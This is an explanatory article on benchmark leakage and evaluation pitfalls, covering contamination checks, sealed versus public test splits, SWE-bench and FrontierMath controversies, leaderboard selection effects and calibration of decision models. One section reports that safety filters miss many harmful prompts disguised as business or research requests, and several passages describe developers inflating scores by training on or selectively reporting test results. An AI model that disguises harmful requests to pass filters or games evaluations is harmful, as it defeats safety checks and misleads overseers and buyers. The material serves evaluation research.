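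If a leaderboard publishes all its test items and answers, scores alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned the task or memorized the answers. Hasan and colleagues call their experiment a worst case, unlikely to resemble ordinary use. But the *Baszta* team had trained a model of similar size on nearly an entire public test without intending to cheat.

### New questions for an old test

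*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k to measure leakage in ordinary models. This new test was made to match GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021. People working for the data company Scale AI wrote its 1,250 problems without help from language models.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final review. The team dropped another 125 so that the remaining answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K.

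Several checks suggested that the two tests were equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two early language models that the team believed had not been trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

The largest drop from the old test to the new one was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 points in the revised version. With 1,250 problems and accuracy around 70%, the standard error is 1.3 points for the new score and about 1.8 points for the gap, if the old test is of similar size. A drop of 8 points is therefore much larger than chance would be expected to produce, but chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points.

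Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all, and the same was true of Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had cleaned the training data of just one model. They thought it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. Memorized answers also add little to the score of a model that already makes few errors. The models that dropped could still do the task. In the first version of the paper, Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but still solved more than 68% of the new problems.

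All these models are long out of date, but an evaluator can use the same method on a current classifier.

### Safety filters on new prompts

For small classifiers, the closest comparison concerns safety filters, which decide whether to block a prompt. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. The accuracies for nine of the filters were:

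| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A filter that rarely blocks anything, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, therefore scores much higher on the public set, even without leakage. LlamaGuard's overall results imply that it caught about 22% of harmful public prompts and 19% of harmful new ones, so the difference in the share of harmless prompts explains most of its 26-point gap.

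The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 91% and 30%, so its drop is real. The drop may come from the disguised wording of the new prompts rather than from leakage, and no filter in the comparison is known to have been trained without the public prompts.

Dang and Ngo found a model that gained on public tests and lost on a private one for a reason other than memorized items. They replaced all the changes that fine-tuning had made to a decision model's weight matrices with constants, which add the same numbers inside the model for every input and so can't store the answer to a particular item. For rycerzes-4B, the constants raised average accuracy on 36 public benchmarks by 10.3 points but lowered accuracy on a private task, classifying types of tax, by 19.2 points. Any memory of public items would have to come from the base model.

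### Searching the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for test items. The *Baszta* team looked for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Looser searches look for a shared run of words (Dang and Ngo used 13) or for texts with many words in common. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of this overlap, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either.

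The measured overlap between test and training data can depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset in which each item has two sentences and a condition for comparing them. Only two complete test items (0.04%) also appeared in the training portion, but 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the conditions did.

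A search can also miss real copies. "I was charged twice for my subscription" has seven words, so a search for runs of 13 words would not find it, even if the training data contained it word for word. The same search would miss a translation, or a paraphrase such as "This month's plan shows two payments on the card", which has no words in common with the original.

The bigger problem is training data that nobody outside the company can search. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B can search the fine-tuning examples for test items, but not the text that the base model learned from. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that the files searched don't contain the kind of match it looked for. Of the 31 model cards that Dang and Ngo read, 11 had no information about training. Górski and colleagues could not audit the training data of three rival filters, so they could only presume that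 it did not include their benchmarks.

A match between a test item and the training data does not prove that a score is inflated. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a speech model, reports that removing test prompts with exact copies in the training data changed the scores but not the overall ranking.

### Testing the model for memory

Other methods look for signs of memory in the model. A language model gives every piece of text a probability based on the text before it, and tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues averaged this over each GSM8K problem:

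score = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters in the problem. An unusually high score suggests that the model has seen that exact wording. The method needs the model's weights, or a service that returns probabilities for the input text. Jev returns probabilities only for the permitted answers, so outsiders can't apply it there.

Models with higher scores on GSM8K tended to drop more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest and highest scores but dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models had high scores and hardly dropped, although their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd had a fairly low score and one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its synthetic training data had passed on the solution steps without the problems.

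Evaluators can also put a marker string, a unique random sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can then find and remove those files before training, and a model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on at least one of them. The method fails when the items are copied without the marker, which dataset tools often do automatically because they load only the text and the label.

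Testing a model on reworded items requires only the ability to run it. Suppose Model A gets 372 of 400 public tickets right, but only 340 when someone has reworded them without changing the correct answers. If it got only the original right in 40 pairs and only the reworded ticket right in 8, McNemar's test gives z = 32/√48 = 4.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Rewording may also have made the tickets harder, so reference models must be run on both versions too.

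| Method | Access needed | What a negative result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | training data | paraphrases, translations, undisclosed data |
| Likelihood of the exact wording | weights or probabilities for the input | items learned in other words |
| Marker string | training data, or a model that writes text | copies without the marker |
| Asking the model to recite items | a model that writes text | items it learned but can't recite |
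| Rewritten items | ability to run the model | leaks that help equally on both versions |

### How OpenAI documented leakage in SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public account of leakage is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which concerns large language models. It explains why OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had published this set of 500 programming tasks in 2024. Each task comes from a real bug in open-source software, and the programmers' fix is also public.

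OpenAI first suspected that test items had entered its training data when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added a setting with that name.

OpenAI then tested three models for memorization of the tasks: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model, GPT-5, received each task with its solution and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and people reviewed the published examples.

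All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact correction from a short piece of a description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a problem and its solution from only the task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI also reported that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description left out. Such faults were common. Reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed.

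Prompting a model to recite test items wouldn't work on a decision model that only picks from a list, because it can't recite anything. Its developer would have to search the training data for the items, and outsiders would have to test the model on rewritten versions of them.

OpenAI advised evaluators to protect test files with passwords and developers to filter out files that contain marker strings. It also recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing had found fewer and milder leaks. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

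## How a sealed score can itself mislead

A developer can't accidentally train on items that nobody has published, so a sealed split is safe from the most common kinds of leakage. But a sealed score can be too high for other reasons, and some of them also shrink the gap between public and sealed accuracy. Suppose Model A's developer obtains the sealed tickets and trains on them, which removes 40% of the model's errors on those tickets. Sealed accuracy rises from 85% to 91%, and the gap falls from 8 points to 2. The model now looks better and more trustworthy, although it still gets only 85% of new tickets right.

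### Repeated scoring on ARC Prize's private tasks

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize. In each task, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and produce a missing grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019. All four contests up to then had shown entrants their scores on these tasks while the contest was still running, about 10,000 scores in all. Each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks, just as repeated feedback does on a public split.

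How much a score reveals about the correct answers depends on the type of answer. On a test of 100 yes/no questions, an entrant whose program can tell the items apart, for example by their order, could change one answer at a time and learn all the correct answers from 101 scores. The answer to an ARC task is a whole grid of up to 900 cells in ten colors, so learning that one guess was wrong rules out almost nothing. Chollet and colleagues called overfitting to the private tasks a significant risk but did not measure it. Entrants could overfit to a sealed test of yes/no questions for decision models after far fewer scores than they would need for ARC.

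The organizers responded by using different tasks for feedback and for the final result. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, 120 "semi-private" tasks supplied the scores during the contest and another 120 private tasks decided the ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams submitted 15,154 entries that year, so the change prevented a great deal of feedback on the private tasks. Some overfitting to those tasks remained possible, because final scores are feedback too and the organizers planned to run the ARC-AGI-2 contest again in 2026. The 2024 report therefore slightly overstated the benefit when it said the separation would eliminate such overfitting.

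ARC Prize now also releases a new version of the test about once a year. Between releases, it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. The gap can also narrow without either problem, because models are approaching a perfect score. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so its gap can't be more than 2.5 points.

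ARC Prize verifies an outside entry only if its public and semi-private scores agree, which for ARC-AGI-2 means to within 3 points. If a system's true accuracy is 50% on both sets, chance error on the 120 semi-private tasks alone would put its two scores more than 3 points apart about half the time, so a very small gap on a test of this size depends a lot on luck.

### Sending sealed questions to a hosted model

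Some models run only on their developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send the sealed questions there to get a score. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember little of the exam, but a company can store every question it receives. The evaluator doesn't send the correct answers, but a classifier's developer can easily supply them, since one person could label 400 support tickets in a few hours.

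ARC Prize calls its tasks "semi-private" because some may leak even though it requires model providers to agree not to keep them. This requirement can also prevent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic required data retention for Claude Fable 5, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model.

The data company Scale AI adopted a stricter rule for its SEAL leaderboards, which rank language models on private questions. According to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only if its developer has never had a model tested on those questions. For major launches, the company may make an exception and gray out the model's entry to mark the risk. The rule addresses logging, but it uses up questions quickly because a leaderboard that had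 scored Jev 1.13.0 would need new ones before it could list Jev 1.14.

On leaderboards for decision models, the same split can be sealed for one entrant and exposed to another. An evaluator can run an open model on its own computers without showing the items to anyone else. Jev runs only as a TypeSafe service, so every test of it sends the items to TypeSafe. The same is true of any hosted model, and it is not evidence that TypeSafe has kept or used the items.

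Hosting also makes it harder to know what the evaluator has tested. Cruz and Aji point out in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) that a hosted service can change during a test or pass requests to undisclosed components, sometimes unintentionally. The score would then describe a different system from the one customers use.

### Splits that share a source

Dividing one pool of items at random keeps the two splits about equally difficult, but it also gives them the same faults.

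Suppose an evaluator labels a pool of support tickets with a language model that mislabels one kind of refund dispute as a technical fault, so 8% of the labels are wrong in both the public and sealed splits. A classifier that is always right would score 92% on each split. Another classifier has learned the same mistake, perhaps from training data labeled by the same language model, and gets 95% of the remaining tickets right. It would score 95.4% on each split, although its true accuracy is 87.4%. The less accurate classifier would rank first, and neither classifier would show a gap between its public and sealed scores.

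Label errors can also hide a real difference between two models. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version of GSM8K, a public test of school math. After researchers corrected the test, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. The researchers could find the label errors because GSM8K is public.

Public and sealed splits can also share a format that models have learned to recognize. Chollet and colleagues argued in their report on the 2025 contest that models can now overfit to ARC's sealed tasks without having seen them, because those tasks are so similar to the public ones. Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the task as grids of digits. In its written reasoning, Gemini called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the correct ARC colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colors.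 The model had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how many points this added to its score, or whether Google had done it deliberately.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games, and its organizers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. A trick that works only on the public games therefore gains nothing on the private ones, but the difference in content makes the gap between public and private scores harder to interpret. The organizers' accounts of which set is harder also conflict. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, describes the private games as significantly more difficult. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects semi-private scores to be higher.

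If the later account is right, equal public and sealed scores could be a warning sign. Suppose reference models score an average of 10 points higher on the sealed games than on the public ones, which is a gap of −10 points. A model with the same score on both then has an excess gap of 10 points.

Developers can prepare for a general type of puzzle even when the sealed test uses different games. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public and might have trained it on similar puzzles, though Anthropic had not explained the gain. On Witness, another private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. A buyer who wanted a model for unfamiliar games would learn more from both results than from either one.

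### What outsiders could not see in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished math problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had set a record score on these problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. According to The Decoder, OpenAI received many of them before it announced o3, and most of the contributing mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Epoch AI's team wrote that the contract had limited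 what the group could say, and that the group should have insisted on being open with contributors.

The same statement mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A developer could keep such a promise and still choose between versions of a model by their scores on the problems. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to check. The affair doesn't show that the score was inflated.

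The 50 held-back problems allowed only a rough independent test. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the other 250 and on those 50 has a standard error of 6.7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

Many of the problems also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. If all of those errors made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 67%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports, citing Epoch AI, that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore distorted the models' scores more than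 their rankings.

Public tests also contain many errors, as SWE-bench Verified showed, but anyone can find and report them. Only people with access to FrontierMath could find and report its errors, and those people included one of the developers being ranked.

The choice of items can be just as hard to check. A sealed split described as "customer support" might consist mostly of refund requests, and a company with mainly technical questions would not know that the score had little bearing on its own questions. The private tests that dominate the Jev Decision Index carry the same risk.

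An evaluator's other business can also create a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI both supplies training data to developers and ranks models. If that data resembles the sealed questions, Scale AI's customers gain an advantage even if nobody copies a question. ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but it publishes its donors' names and gives sponsors no access to the private tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it.

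### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people write their own questions, compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Most of the questions are new, so a developer can't gain much by memorizing old ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found another way scores could become inflated.

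The Arena had let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The main beneficiaries in the study's data were Meta, Google and Amazon. Truong and colleagues report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before publishing one. The Arena's statistical model assumes that the published scores are an unbiased sample, and a company that withholds its weaker results violates that assumption.

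In a simulation, testing just 10 versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and found that this could improve a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical, in which case the gain can only be luck. When the versions really differ, part of the gain comes from finding a better model, so the simulated 100 points don't measure the inflation in any particular company's score.

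Publishing only the best of several sealed scores can make the gap between a classifier's public and sealed accuracy look misleadingly good. Suppose a developer has ten versions that are all 85% accurate, gets a score for each on 400 sealed items, and publishes only the best. That version's sealed score will average about 87.7% by luck alone. Its public score played no part in the choice, so it is still about 85%. The gap, public minus sealed, is therefore about −2.7 points, and the model appears to do better on hidden items than on public ones.

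Truong and colleagues also cite evidence that proprietary models from the leading companies appeared in more Arena comparisons than open models and stayed on the leaderboard longer. This gave those companies more data on what voters liked.

### How much protection secrecy gives

A sealed test can't contaminate a model if nobody outside the evaluator's team ever sees it, but an evaluator who tests hosted models can't keep the questions that secret. Some advocates still make very strong claims for sealed tests. Scale AI announced its datasets as ones "that can't be gamed". The description of a 2026 session on private benchmarks at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, said that contamination "becomes impossible by design" if a model has never seen the test.

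The advocates are right that public tests can fail badly. Truong and colleagues cite an example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If PL-Guard had been sealed, the team behind the Polish safety classifier could not have trained on it by accident. Developers of small classifiers collect public datasets in bulk, so their most likely accident is training on test data, which a sealed split prevents.

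Cruz and Aji propose a "sealed exam" in which the organizers keep the tasks secret until the models have taken the test, and then publish everything. They criticize permanently closed benchmarks because outsiders can't learn from them or check them. They write that a sealed exam would give stronger evidence that a model can handle new tasks, but wouldn't prove that it had never seen similar ones. They have not yet tried it.

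The main evidence against relying on secrecy comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 language-model benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated, in their sense, when the best models score so close together near the top that it can no longer tell them apart. To measure this, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

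saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five best models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the difference between first and fifth becomes large relative to the chance error. Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that evaluators should not rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

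The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference, there would still be a 6% chance that none of those four would be among the 29, so even that result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study therefore can't rule out that secrecy helps a lot.

Saturation also differs from leakage. A sealed test that hasn't leaked still becomes saturated when several models learn to do the task, and leakage can make a test look less saturated. If the five best models all score about 85% and one of them then trains on the test items and reaches 95%, the gap between first and fifth grows and the index falls. To measure leakage, the researchers would have had to compare each model's scores on public and sealed items, which the index doesn't do.

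The share of saturated benchmarks also depends on how one measures chance error. Because the benchmarks differed so much in size, the researchers replaced the number of items with its square root, treating a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. If the best model on such a test scores 90% and the fifth best 85%, the index is about 0.32, which counts as moderate saturation. With the ordinary formula, the difference would be more than ten standard errors and the index would be practically zero. Switching to the ordinary formula kept the benchmarks in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The choice of formula also affects the finding that larger tests are less saturated, since more items shrink the standard error and so automatically lower the index.

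Keeping a test secret does not keep it difficult. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Better models, familiarity with the format and leaked tasks could all have contributed. A test on which the leading models score 97% can hardly rank them, even if its items stay secret.

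### Private items and a public design

Truong and colleagues try to settle the argument by separating a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the questions and answers. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They argue that evaluators should keep the content private and publish the design, and they compare five tests:

| Test | What stays private | What is public | Main weakness |
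|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | current questions | specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | the same secrecy would be too weak for AI models, whose owners can log questions |
| US government test of face recognition | test images, often even after the evaluation | protocols and detailed results | outsiders learn little about the specific tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | questions and scoring thresholds | general method | outsiders can't reproduce results, and Scale AI also supplies training data |
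| Chatbot Arena | users' new questions, until after the vote | scoring method and logs | private testing and unequal exposure |
| HELM, from Stanford | very little | questions, model outputs and code | test items can enter training data |

The face-recognition test shows that a test can be both secret and trusted. Its organizer, the standards agency NIST, sells no competing product, tests every vendor on the same hidden images and publishes detailed error analyses. The leaderboards for decision models have no comparable neutral organizer. But the researchers chose the five cases as illustrations to support a position, and the ratings are their own judgments.

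Truong and colleagues are less clear about the scoring rule. They count it as part of the content, which they want to keep private, but elsewhere they ask evaluators to disclose their scoring methods. One argument for hiding it comes from an economic model they cite, in which an evaluator tells developers that it will use one of two sets of weights but not which one. A cautious developer then works on every skill instead of only the one that counts most. But if the rule is hidden, readers can't check what a ranking rewards. JevBench publishes its weights, so a buyer can work out how much a model's price affects its rank.

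Publishing the design would have revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath if the design had to state who paid for the items and who could see them. Finding the wrong answers would still have required the items themselves. An evaluator can let outside experts inspect the items in confidence, or publish them after use, as Cruz and Aji propose, and write new ones for the next round.

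## What accuracy on either split leaves out about real use

A model can be 90% accurate on both the public and the sealed split and still fail in use. An evaluator usually asks each question in one wording, lists the options in one order, counts only the top answer and draws both splits from the same kind of text. A buyer's software may differ on all of these points. Comparing the two scores won't reveal this problem, because both splits have the same limitations.

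### Option order and wording

On JevBench, the 4-billion-parameter model open-alternative-jev got 72% of the yes/no judging items right when "yes" was the first option. When Benchmark Heaven put "no" first, it got 21%, far below chance. If a model ignored the question and always chose the option in the same position, its two scores would add up to 100%. These add up to 93%, so position probably decided most of the answers.

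Larger models are sensitive to the order of answer options too. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) gave ten decision models the same questions with the options in several orders, so that each option appeared once in every position. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, it was 14% to 64% lower than average accuracy. On a test of recognizing what a user wants, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but 44.2% with 151.

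Part of that fall comes from the measure, because more options also mean more orders. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right in each order would be right in all 4 orders 96% of the time, but would be right in all 151 orders only 22% of the time. The flip rate, which is how often two orders lead to different answers, doesn't have this problem. It averaged 17.7% over seven datasets for Kev 4B and 5.9% for d3-mini, a model of similar size.

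A model's answers can change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which tests models on tasks with images, reordering the options changed 24% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, but changed its accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The eight decision models in the comparison changed 10.6% of their answers on average. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that order mostly affects which of its few highest-ranked options a model picks, so it matters most to buyers whose categories are easily confused.

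The wording of the question also matters. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how survey respondents chose to travel. OpenAI's decision model was right 51%, 62% and 64% of the time under three different wordings. Changing the order of the options moved Jev's accuracy by up to 17.5 points under one wording, but much less under the best one. A conventional statistical model of travel choice reached 69%.

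Asking the same question with its options in several orders and averaging the probabilities reduces the problem. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained, averaging over eight random orders cut the difference between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to 3.5, but took about eight times as much computation. They removed the difference entirely by changing the model so that it processes each option with the question but without the other options. Making this change without retraining the model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Customers of a hosted service can't make this change, but they can test several orders and choose a wording that gives stable answers.

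### Decision thresholds

For a yes/no question, evaluators usually count a probability of 0.5 or more as a yes. In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, an experiment for the newsletter Future Shock, Zinner (2026) gave five models a rule and some facts and asked whether the facts were enough to settle the answer. Cloudflare's Clef Flash was best at ranking cases with enough information above cases without it. But it gave all 120 answerable cases a probability below 0.5, so at that threshold it would have called every one unanswerable.

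Jev recognized only 3 of the 120 and ranked the cases less reliably than any of the others. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev found slightly more answerable cases than Clef Flash, but Clef Flash's probabilities were more useful for sorting them. Zinner did not test other thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how well either model would do at its best threshold.

Saha and Hamel Husain did tune the thresholds in a test of six decision models, published in October 2026. They used 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had already marked which logs contained a fault, such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a human. Each model estimated the probability that each log contained a fault.

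The test compared the default threshold of 0.50 with the threshold that gave each model its highest F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faults that the model catches). Husain and Saha also set a minimum of 80% for both precision and recall, as they would for an automatic alert system. Perplexity Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could meet both minimums at some threshold, but Jev, Liquid AI's smaller d1 and Clef Flash could not. Tuning the threshold helped d1 and Clef Flash most, so a comparison at the default would have understated those two most. OpenAI's model was the best at separating faulty logs from sound ones.

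With only 100 logs, a model near the minimums could pass or fail by chance. If half the logs contained a fault, a measured recall of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The test is stronger evidence that the default threshold can be wrong than that these three models are the right ones to buy.

### Calibration

Some software acts on a classifier's probabilities, for example by sending only uncertain tickets to a person. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) checked whether Jev's probabilities are reliable enough for this. The messages came from Banking77, a dataset with 77 categories of customer request. Jev's top answer was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%.

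Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. These figures imply that the answers below 1.0, taken together, had an average confidence of about 0.80 and were right about 67% of the time.

A simple correction, called temperature scaling, makes every probability less extreme or more extreme by the same rule:

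corrected pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With T = 1.5, for example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.81 and 0.19. Islam measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy on messages not used to choose T. Choosing T with 50 labeled messages reduced the typical difference from 9.2 to 5.9 points, and using 400 reduced it only to 5.8.

The correction never changes which option comes first, so it leaves accuracy at 79.5%. It also can't help when the correct option has a probability of exactly zero, as happened with 6.2% of the messages, because zero stays zero at any temperature. Even so, the confidence was useful for deciding which messages to send to a person. Islam estimated that 58% to 60% of the messages could be handled without one if the company wanted 95% of the automatic answers to be right.

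Banking77 is a public dataset and TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, so Jev may have trained on Banking77's messages. If it did, it may be less accurate on a bank's new messages, and its confident answers may be less reliable.

On other tasks, Jev's probabilities were wrong in different ways. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared Jev's answers about Texas police crash reports with human judgments and found that the probabilities were not extreme enough. The correction that helped with the banking messages would have made these probabilities worse. A correction fitted to the crash reports reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

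In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the items in a task about recognizing empathy in conversations, but only 38% of those answers were right. Sending the items below that threshold to a person would have left most of the errors in place. On a task about features of Indian English, where they had expected poor calibration, Jev was the best calibrated of the 22 models in the main comparison.

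Correcting a model's probabilities can make them more accurate on new data of the same kind but less accurate on data from other fields. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a passage was relevant to a search query. Of the passages to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9, people judged only 66% relevant. The researchers fitted a two-parameter correction to judgments from 2019. On a collection from 2021, it lowered Jev's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.213 to 0.147. On four collections from other fields, the same correction raised the average score from 0.197 to 0.214.

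### Rare cases

The mix of classes in a test can differ greatly from the mix in real use. Suppose a safety filter catches 95% of harmful messages (its sensitivity) and lets through 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). It could then score 95% accuracy on both splits of a balanced test, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

Suppose a filter correctly classifies 95% of harmful messages and 95% of harmless ones. In use, only 1% of messages may be harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter would then catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, would be correct.

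| Share of messages that are harmful | Alarms per 10,000 messages | Share of alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 95% |

Accuracy stays at 95% in every row, so measuring it on real traffic wouldn't reveal the problem either. When 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

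Two filters with the same score on a balanced test can behave very differently in use. A filter with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 97%, and so does one with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the first filter misses 5 of them and raises 99 false alarms, while the second misses 1 and raises 495. As a result, 49% of the first filter's alarms are right, compared with 17% of the second's. A buyer needs sensitivity and specificity separately to choose between them.

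A change in the share of harmful messages also spoils calibration. If a filter's probabilities are correct on a test where half the messages are harmful, a message with a probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 of being harmful. When harmful messages make up 1% of the traffic, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the true probability is about 0.16. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) warns that a calibration holds only for the share and definition of positive cases used to fit it.

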